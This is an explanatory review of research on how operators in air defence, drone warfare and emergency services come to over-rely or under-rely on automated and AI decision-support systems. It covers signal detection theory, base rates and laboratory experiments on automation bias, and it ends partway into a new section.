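# How operators and AI-enabled systems interact in combat and emergencies

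## Human operators, automated systems and what emergencies change

Air-defence crews, drone pilots, airline pilots and emergency call-takers work with machines that detect and classify things and often propose what to do next. Researchers call anyone who runs, supervises or acts on the output of an automated system an operator. They have studied operators since at least the 1950s, mostly in controlled, calm conditions. Combat and real emergencies are much harder to study, and a wrong decision there about whether to rely on the machine's output can kill people.

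A warship's radar may pick up an unexpected aircraft closing on the ship. Software turns the radar returns into a track on a screen, showing the aircraft's speed, height and course, and sends a query through identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio system that military aircraft and defences use to recognise their own side. If no reply comes, the aircraft may be hostile, or it may be friendly with a broken transponder. The operator in the ship's operations room has seconds to label the track, and the commander has to decide whether to fire. A 1991 US Navy training manual, quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), warned crews that the IFF equipment itself might be faulty and advised them to get as many air units as possible onto the contact. If a crew had no time for that, the manual advised, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

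An error can enter this chain when the IFF receiver misses a reply, the software attaches the wrong label, the operator misreads a correct label, or the commander applies a rule that no longer fits the situation. Much the same chain exists when an analyst checks vehicles that software has picked out of drone video, or when software alerts a call-taker that a caller may be describing a cardiac arrest. In both cases the software is an AI decision-support system, meaning that it uses AI to detect, rank or recommend and leaves a person to accept or reject the result.

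### Forms of control

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for people who command and design US air defences, reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that describes how control is divided between an operator and a computer. At the first level, the operator does everything. At the fifth, the computer carries out its own suggestion only if the operator approves, an arrangement now widely known as human in the loop. At the sixth, the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, which is human on the loop. At the tenth, the computer acts and ignores the operator.

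Two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, let crews move along part of this scale. Kahn and colleagues compare the modes. In manual identification, the operator weighs a track's location, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions and decides whether it is a friend, an unknown or an enemy. In automatic identification, the computer does this. For firing, the computer can either pick out threatening targets for a person to engage or fire at whatever meets preset parameters unless a person halts it. A crew can therefore keep the final say over firing after the computer has identified the target, in which case the operator who approves the launch is in the loop but most of the judgement has already been made.

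The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The directive calls it operator-supervised if operators can step in and stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "human in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "human on the loop" with the operator-supervised one.

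These categories depend on policy as well as engineering. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited in Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. The categories also become less distinct during combat. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a search for each tank separately. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

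Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a machine acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Hawley and colleagues argue that this job is different from operating a machine by hand and in some respects harder. The supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The supervisor also has to maintain situation awareness, a grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next, without constantly handling the system, which used to provide that awareness.

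### Fixed rules and learned models

Kahn and colleagues describe the automation in Patriot and Aegis as applying set criteria, so that a track with a certain speed, course and IFF response gets a certain label. Such a system can be wrong, sometimes badly, but engineers can write down its rules, and an operator can in principle learn them and work out where they will fail.

Engineers build a machine-learning system from examples instead of writing its rules themselves. To make an image classifier, they collect many labelled pictures, say of tanks and trucks, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. They cannot simply read the resulting rule off the model afterwards. Large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text, can summarise intelligence reports or draft courses of action for a commander. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown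 University warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce. It adds that language models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions of what an enemy will do, for which accurate models do not exist.

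Much of the evidence from actual combat concerns older, rule-based systems. It still bears on AI because operators face nearly the same task of accepting or rejecting an output under pressure. The comparison is weakest where operators use their knowledge of how the machine works. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1980 argument that people trust a component less if it is a black box to them than if they understand its logic, and a modern classifier is a black box even to most of its engineers.

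### Too much reliance and too little

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. In an emergency, an operator can easily have one without the other, for example by trusting a system but having no time to switch it on.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated systems, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a crew fires on an airliner that the software has marked as hostile. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine gave no alert, as when a sentry with a silent detector overlooks a drone in plain view. Complacency is a closely related failure in which people stop checking a machine that usually works. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course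 for 24 hours before it ran aground. That voyage was long and quiet, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds complacency when operators handle several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, as it would in a busy command post.

Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people neglect or under-use a capable machine. For example, a crew might mute an alarm after a week of false alerts. Parasuraman and Riley, who gave the term its usual meaning in 1997, traced much disuse to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the condition it is meant to detect is actually present. Algorithm aversion overlaps with disuse but refers to rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. *Monitoring Human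 Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls this under-reliance and gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, notes research showing that the same operators often both over-rely and under-rely on automation.

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. For example, an operator might accept the software's labels on a clear day and ask for a second source once jamming starts. Lee and See add a requirement they call resolution. If a system's capability drops sharply and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor, even if that trust was about right on average.

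### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

A piece of advice can have one of four outcomes. Their names in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), and the air-defence examples are hypothetical.

| | The operator follows the advice | The operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct adherence: the crew engages a real missile | Detrimental overriding: the crew holds fire and the missile hits |
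| The advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence: the crew fires on an airliner marked as hostile | Corrective overriding: the crew recognises the airliner and holds fire |

Errors of omission fit the table only if a silent alarm counts as advice that nothing is there.

Counting all four matters because overall accuracy can hide what the person contributed. If a system is right nine times in ten, an operator who accepts everything will also be right nine times in ten, without judging anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses the term "appropriate reliance" only for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how easily people fall short of that standard. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an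 assessment of the specifications. Participants who could see both assessments followed the combined advice more often when the two agreed, although the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time in either case, so agreement did not help anyone spot the errors.

A stricter measure of over-reliance also takes into account what the person thought before receiving advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which over-reliance means starting with the right answer, receiving wrong advice and switching. If the person already agreed with the machine, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. Laboratory researchers therefore record a first answer before they reveal the advice. Crews in combat rarely leave such a record, and the right answer may also be unknown. For example, if a crew holds fire and the contact turns away, the crew may never learn what the contact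 was.

### What differs from a calm study

The people pricing cars took part online, and their mistakes harmed no one. An operator in combat or an emergency may face any or all of the following.

- The operator is in personal danger, and so are the people nearby.
- Time is very short. US Army guidance from 2002 pointed out that once Patriot has classified a target as a ballistic missile, the operator has very little time in which to decide.
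- Crews work tired, sometimes after days of alerts.
- An adversary is trying to make the system fail. The Department of Defense includes jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of weapon failure.
- Equipment degrades. Data links drop and sensors break, and the operator may not know which part of the picture is missing.
- The base rate changes, sometimes within hours.
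- Many alarms arrive at once, so that checking one means neglecting the others.
- The results are irreversible. Nobody can recall a missile that has hit an airliner.
- Orders from above narrow the choice in advance. Rules of engagement say when a crew may fire, and doctrine can decide which mode the machine runs in: the same Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default.

It is easy to underestimate how much a change in the base rate affects the reliability of an alarm. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of all others. In a quiet week, 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile. The classifier flags 9 of those and about 50 harmless ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real. In a heavy raid, 300 of 1,000 are hostile, and the same classifier flags 270 of them and 35 harmless aircraft, so almost 89% of its alarms are real. An operator who learned to doubt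 the alarm in the quiet week will still doubt it during a raid, when most alarms are real, and one who learned to trust it during the raid will endanger friendly aircraft once the raid is over.

Reliance that people learned, or that researchers measured, in calm conditions may not hold under conditions like these. On training, Hawley and colleagues note that instructors cannot simulate faults nobody has yet discovered, and that normal practice does not always develop the skills that extreme situations demand. For research, the issue is ecological validity, or how closely a study's conditions match those in which its results are meant to hold. It is also unclear which way reliance would change. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, workload and stress can either worsen or reduce automation bias, and theories of how people behave under threat offer competing predictions.

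The evidence ranges from tightly controlled to barely controlled. Laboratory experiments can vary one condition at a time, but they involve no real danger. Experiments with soldiers, cadets and military pilots use people with the relevant training, and exercises and staged emergencies can add fatigue, confusion and a live opponent. Evidence from real military events includes investigations of mistaken shootdowns, some of them friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), interviews with drone crews in Ukraine, and records of AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran. Civilian evidence comes from trials of systems at work in emergency call centres and hospitals, from aircraft emergencies, and from robots at disaster sites.

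## Theories of how danger and time pressure affect reliance on machines

A crew under attack has less time to check what its equipment reports, more to lose from a mistake and different expectations about what is in the sky. Some of these changes could increase its reliance on machines and others could reduce it. Someone with five seconds to decide may accept the software's label for an aircraft because checking it would take ten, but the same person may refuse to fire on a computer's recommendation because the aircraft could be carrying 200 passengers.

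### Why pressure might increase reliance

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias through attention. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and they can easily give less of it to a machine that has been right for weeks. They check the raw data less often, and when nothing bad happens, they become more likely to skip the next check. On this account, time pressure and overload should lead people to follow more wrong advice, because they have less attention left for checking the machine's answers.

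Some of the experiments that Lee and See review support this. People who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. The multitasking result also held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults. Lee and See also suggest that an operator who seldom looks at a reliable machine may be checking it about as often as its failure rate justifies. Even an ideal monitor would then miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove carelessness.

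Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed what happens when an operator has to take over from an automated system. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but one who is out of practice overshoots and makes it oscillate. The operator then cannot easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the oscillation. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state, and those who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to see what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to act has no such preparation, and usually has to act because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

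Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to approve a computer's decisions. Designers install the computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For failures that develop within seconds, she concluded that only a reliable automatic response was adequate, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. This advice is hard to apply to air defence, because the attacker sets the pace.

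An operator who is unready to take over may stay with a failing system or may take control and handle it badly, so unreadiness differs somewhat from over-reliance on the machine. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

### Why danger might reduce reliance

Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, which was in fact the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants believed their partner was a machine. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a colleague but feel solely responsible for what a machine does. If so, danger would make them less willing to delegate to a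 machine, especially when the decision is a moral one, such as whether to kill. The result may not apply to missile crews, though, and responsibility could also make a crew more likely to follow the computer if they expect more blame for overriding it.

According to Lee and See, operators also tend to choose manual control when they are confident in themselves and distrust the system. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Experts may also recognise a familiar pattern and settle on a response before any advice arrives, which is called recognition-primed decision making. This would protect them from some wrong advice but lead them to reject right advice when a situation only looks familiar. But expertise does not always reduce reliance. In one comparison, students were more self-confident than pilots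 and less willing to hand tasks to automation, apparently because the pilots were more used to it.

Operators who trust a machine because of a general rule, such as "this system passed its tests, so it works", can lose that trust in abnormal conditions because the rule no longer seems to apply. In an emergency, they could therefore abandon a machine that is still working properly.

Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. The effect of time pressure depends largely on what happens if the operator does nothing. Running out of time produces reliance if the system fires unless someone stops it, and disuse if the operator has to open a menu to get the recommendation. Neither outcome is more than weak evidence of what the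 operator thinks of the machine.

### How trust changes over time

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator may base this attitude on the machine's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust, perceived risk, workload and self-confidence together shape whether the operator intends to rely on the machine, and practical limits such as time then determine whether the operator acts on that intention. Using the machine gives the operator new evidence about it, which changes their trust. An operator who distrusts a system and leaves it off may never find out that it has improved.

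Danger affects several parts of this process at once, so the framework as a whole does not give a single prediction about more or less reliance. It is more specific about timing. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes. In its simplest form:

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

T is current trust, T* is the level that the machine's present performance would eventually produce, and τ (tau) is the time constant, which sets how quickly T approaches T*. A time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance.

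Suppose, for illustration, that τ is two hours and jamming suddenly makes a system less accurate. After half an hour, trust has moved only about 22% of the way to its new level, and the attack may already be over. The experiments behind the equation used simulated industrial plants, and a frightening failure might well change trust faster. Lee and See note that trust tends to reflect a machine's worst behaviour, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant error.

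### How much evidence should a crew require?

Signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians developed in the 1950s, distinguishes between how well the evidence separates two kinds of case and how readily a person says yes. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies the theory to yes-or-no questions, including "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" A fast, low aircraft that does not answer an IFF query is more likely to be hostile than a slow one that does, but some harmless aircraft look threatening and some attackers look harmless. Lowering the threshold for calling an aircraft hostile therefore catches more attackers but also mislabels more harmless aircraft.

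Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the threshold that gives the best results on average. The decision-maker compares how likely the evidence would be if the aircraft were hostile with how likely it would be if the aircraft were harmless. The aircraft should count as hostile when the ratio of the two is at least:

R = (1 − p) / p × F / M

Here p is the base rate of hostile aircraft. F is how much worse a false alarm is than the correct decision in the same case, and M is the same measure for a miss.

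Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile on a quiet patrol, and shooting down a harmless one is ten times as bad as missing an attacker. R is 999 × 10, or 9,990, so the evidence has to favour "hostile" by almost 10,000 to 1. In a heavy raid, suppose half the aircraft are hostile and missing an attacker is twice as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. R falls to 0.5, and the crew should call an aircraft hostile even when the evidence slightly favours "harmless".

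Combat does not always lower the threshold. When a raid ends and friendly aircraft return through the same airspace, the base rate falls and R rises again, perhaps within minutes. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A crew thinking mainly of its own survival would set a lower one than a government thinking of airline passengers. Rules of engagement can settle part of that disagreement in advance, but the base rate can still change during the fighting.

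Poor evidence makes expectations more important. Landy measures the quality of the evidence by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. Base rates and the harm from each kind of error move the best threshold by ln(R)/d′, where R combines the two. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and d′ is 2, a rise in the share of hostile aircraft from one in 1,000 to one in two moves this part of the threshold by about 3.5 standard deviations. If jamming has reduced d′ to 1, the shift is about 6.9. A rational crew with a degraded radar picture therefore has to depend more on what it expected to see, and an outdated expectation does more harm.

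Landy reports that when base rates or payoffs change, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but less than the formula prescribes. If crews do the same, they will be too reluctant to call aircraft hostile when most are hostile, and too willing when almost none are.

### How much an alert is worth

A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 95% of hostile contacts and leaves 99% of harmless ones unflagged. The table applies these rates to 100,000 contacts in two settings.

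| | Half of contacts are hostile | One contact in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alerts | 500 | 999 |
| Chance that an alert is right | about 99% | about 9% |
| Chance that an unflagged contact is hostile | about 1 in 21 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Labels correct if the operator always follows the classifier | 97% | 99% |
| Labels correct if the operator calls everything harmless | 50% | 99.9% |

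On the quiet patrol, an operator who ignores the classifier labels more contacts correctly than one who always follows it, but misses all 100 attackers. Acting on every alert would mean firing on 999 harmless contacts to hit 95 hostile ones, so a sensible operator treats an alert as a reason to look further. In the raid, looking further would mostly delay fire on real attackers, so acting on every alert makes sense.

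The raid also makes the absence of an alert a less reliable sign of safety. An operator on the quiet patrol can safely give unflagged contacts little attention, but in the raid 2,500 hostile contacts produce no alert. Moving from patrol to combat therefore calls for more trust in alerts and less in their absence, so asking only whether crews should rely on the system more or less is too simple.

An alert from this classifier is 95 times as likely for a hostile contact as for a harmless one, a figure that can be compared directly with R. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, R is 999 on the quiet patrol, so other evidence has to favour "hostile" by more than 10 to 1 before the crew acts on the alert. In the raid R is 1, so other evidence has to favour "harmless" by more than 95 to 1 before the crew dismisses the alert. These thresholds apply only if the other evidence is independent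 of the alert. An operator who looks again at the radar track that misled the classifier may repeat its mistake.

### Whether to check the machine

Operators also have to detect the machine's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this as a signal detection task and notes that poor displays or too little viewing time can make people miss relevant cues. Time pressure could therefore make operators worse at telling right advice from wrong, regardless of how willing they are to accept advice in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the threshold formula to people checking AI output and warns that a test that scores only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. A military drill scored this way could teach crews to reject good advice.

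*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a formal model of how long people should spend checking. A simple version assumes that each extra second of checking catches the same fraction of the errors that remain. If q is the machine's error rate, L the cost of an error that gets through, w the cost of each second and λ (lambda) the speed at which checking finds errors, a person who balances these costs perfectly will let through errors at a rate of:

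w / (λL)

When the machine improves, a well-calibrated person spends less time checking, so just as many errors get through. This result holds only while the machine is unreliable enough to be worth checking, and it depends on the assumption about how checking finds errors.

The formula also shows why "danger" is too vague to predict reliance. Danger makes errors more harmful, which favours more checking, but it often makes delay more harmful too, which favours less. If both kinds of harm increase tenfold, the best amount of checking does not change. *Counting the Bandages* advises people who cannot judge their model accurately to trust it too little rather than too much. That is sound advice when checking only adds working time, but a ship's crew that keeps checking a correct missile warning may lose the ship.

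### When conditions no longer match the training data

The examples so far assume that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay constant as the mix of contacts changes. Both can also change under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in the training data because of, for example, smoke, a new type of drone, a damaged sensor or a decoy. Suppose sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity to 90%. If half the contacts are hostile, an alert is still right 87.5% of the time, and a busy crew may not notice the drop from 99%. But the chance that an unflagged contact is hostile rises from about 5% to 25%. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that an alert is right falls from about 9% to 0.7%.

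The system may give no sign of the problem. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they can no longer control it, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Image classifiers often do not, because a model trained only on the labels "tank" and "truck" will normally assign one of them to an image of something else.

Training can mislead even an operator who learns well from it. Instructors have good reason to fill a session with threats, because an hour of harmless tracks gives little practice in fighting. But if half the simulated contacts are hostile, the operator learns that alerts from the classifier in the table are right 99% of the time, when on a quiet patrol they are right 9% of the time. The simulated contacts may also resemble the data that engineers used to build the classifier, which would make it more accurate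 in training than on patrol.

Training sessions are also short. After 100 correct outputs in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to the conditions the operator saw. An enemy can make those conditions less relevant by learning which inputs the classifier gets wrong and producing more of them.

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which crews may use AI decision-support systems, and prepare crews to change the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Changing the settings also changes how strong the evidence from an alert is. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast-cancer diagnosis, in which a strict threshold detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a more lenient one detects 95% and wrongly flags 50%. A positive result is 4 times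 as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without under the strict threshold, but only 1.9 times as likely under the lenient one, so it is weaker evidence of cancer. Similarly, a crew that switches its software to a more sensitive setting should put less weight on each alert.

Practice can still help. Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies instead of fixed responses, and using simulators to give them experience of rare events known to the trainer but not to them.

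### Testable predictions

Experiments and field records can test the following predictions.

- If limited attention is the main cause of over-reliance, operators with less time should consult less raw data and follow more wrong advice. Taking other tasks away from them should reduce the effect.
- If the default matters more than trust, a short deadline should increase reliance on systems that act unless someone stops them, and reduce the use of systems that an operator has to switch on or consult.
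- If responsibility breeds aversion, higher stakes with the same time limit should lead people to reject more advice, both right and wrong. If higher stakes mainly produce better checking, people should reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.
- If experts act on patterns they have already recognised, advice that arrives late should change their decisions less often than it changes those of novices. This should help them when the advice is wrong and harm them when the situation is only superficially familiar.
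- If Bainbridge is right about readiness, operators who have only been monitoring should take over more slowly and make more mistakes than equally experienced operators who have recently been controlling the system by hand.
- If trust lags behind performance, operators should keep their old habits for a time after the base rate or the machine's accuracy changes abruptly, and their errors should decline gradually.
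- If operators weigh expectations and evidence roughly as signal detection theory recommends, jamming should make their decisions depend more on what they heard in the briefing beforehand.
- If operators adjust their checking to the machine's error rate, more accurate software should shorten their checks without necessarily reducing the number of errors that get past them.

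## Laboratory experiments in calm conditions

Psychologists have tested some of these predictions in the laboratory by giving the same task to people with and without a machine's help. If they assign the help at random, a clear difference in errors between the groups is very probably due to the help. The experimenters also know every right answer, so they can measure how often people follow bad advice and reject good advice. But most participants are students or online volunteers, who lose at most a small reward for a mistake.

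### Events the machine failed to announce

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

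Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They made these errors even though they estimated, on average, that the aid was about 82% reliable, below its actual reliability of 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

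The aid still improved performance overall, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid got about 11 more right than those without it, and on the other 12 they got about six more wrong. Each failure of the aid therefore reduced accuracy about four times as much as each correct message raised it. If students had relied on the aid to the same extent however often it failed, the benefit would have disappeared at an error rate of about 20%, not far above the actual 12%. A missed warning had no consequences in this simulator because the gauge returned to normal by itself after ten seconds.

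Adding a second person made no significant difference to these errors when Skitka tested 144 students on a shorter version of the task, alone or in pairs. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor the display and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other work. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

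Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of automation bias did follow fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. With only 48 crews of each size, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error per crew, and two students with five minutes' practice do not represent a trained crew well.

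### Rejecting a better machine

Experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory found the opposite problem. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill for three-quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained a soldier, more or less camouflaged. The researchers told the students that a computer program had scanned each slide for contrasts that suggested a person.

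In one experiment, students saw the program's verdict before they answered. Their error rate was 27% when the program was wrong and 13% when it was right, and the pattern was the same whether the program was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The wrong verdicts may not have caused all of the extra errors, because people without an aid also make mistakes after such a short glimpse.

In related experiments, students answered before they saw the program's verdict. At the end they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Of the students who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors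 as they had over 200 trials.

Some students said they trusted themselves more than the program, and others said a reward should reflect their own work. Their expectations may also have mattered, since before they started they predicted that the program would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a human helper about 46. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), who ran three experiments with nearly 275 students, attribute the disuse to a belief that automation should be perfect, which makes each visible error more damaging. Feedback about the program's better record, given after every slide or at the end, reduced disuse.

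The order probably helps explain why students over-relied on advice that came before their own answer and under-relied on advice that came after it, but the experiments also measured different things. Students who saw the verdict first were judging individual slides, whereas the coupon choice asked students to give up their whole score. A soldier scanning a treeline doesn't face that choice, so the 81% is a poor guide to how often soldiers would dismiss a detector's individual warnings.

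### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defence. They recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned which features distinguished their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's, then practised on five clear pictures with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, the identifying features were partly or fully hidden, and participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The five harder rounds always came last.

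After participants gave their first answer, what they saw next was chosen at random. Some received no advice and had to keep their answer. Others received a right or wrong recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Those who received a recommendation could then change their answer or keep it.

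Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their AI background, an index that combined a short knowledge quiz with familiarity with AI and experience of using it. The estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and the best informed know when to question it.

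The downward part of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The models that included AI background explained only about 1% of the variation in switching, by an approximate measure, so AI background is a poor predictor of what any one person will do. People who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. Participants deferred most to the human analyst when advisers were described as extensively tested, but preferred the algorithm when advisers were described as still in testing.

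Switching is an awkward measure of automation bias because it counts both people who corrected a mistake and people who abandoned a right answer. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of participants' skill. Assuming that few people dropped an answer the advice had confirmed, a 23% switching rate would mean that they switched in nearly half of the disagreements, following advice no more accurate than chance. Their own judgement was only slightly better than chance, with an average practice score of 2.65 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

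Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than created one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people tell good advice from bad. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft. A later repeat of the task with West Point cadets tests that assumption.

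### Consistent machines and difficult checks

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reports automation bias in people doing a single task, although most human-factors researchers had long thought that it arose only when people had several tasks to do at once. Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers and found 40 suitable studies, six of them in health care. The single tasks in which the bias appeared typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to verify. For example, a doctor who doubts a computer's reading of a heart trace has to interpret the trace again. The evidence was patchy, and few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the machine than without it.

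People also seem to check a machine less when its performance is consistent. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants did two flight tasks by hand while automation handled a third, monitoring. They over-relied on the automation when its accuracy stayed constant at 87.5% or even 56.25%, but relied on it appropriately when its accuracy alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. People may have no occasion to revise their first impression of a steady machine, which would make a system with a long, uneventful peacetime record a particular concern.

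The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, falling from 82% to 46%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

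Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both types of error against a condition with no alerts. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for some patients and no alerts for others. For the rest, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. The students could look up any drug in a reference work and were instructed always to double-check the alerts.

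| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Students withheld a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Neither interruptions nor expanding the case from six pieces of information to 17 made a significant difference to these errors. This is some evidence against the view that over-reliance grows steadily with the demands on people's attention. But the interruptions were brief and came only once per case. Students who received wrong alerts also missed almost 80% of the dangerous medicines even in the simple cases, which left little room for more errors in the harder ones.

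### Less time to look and less time to decide

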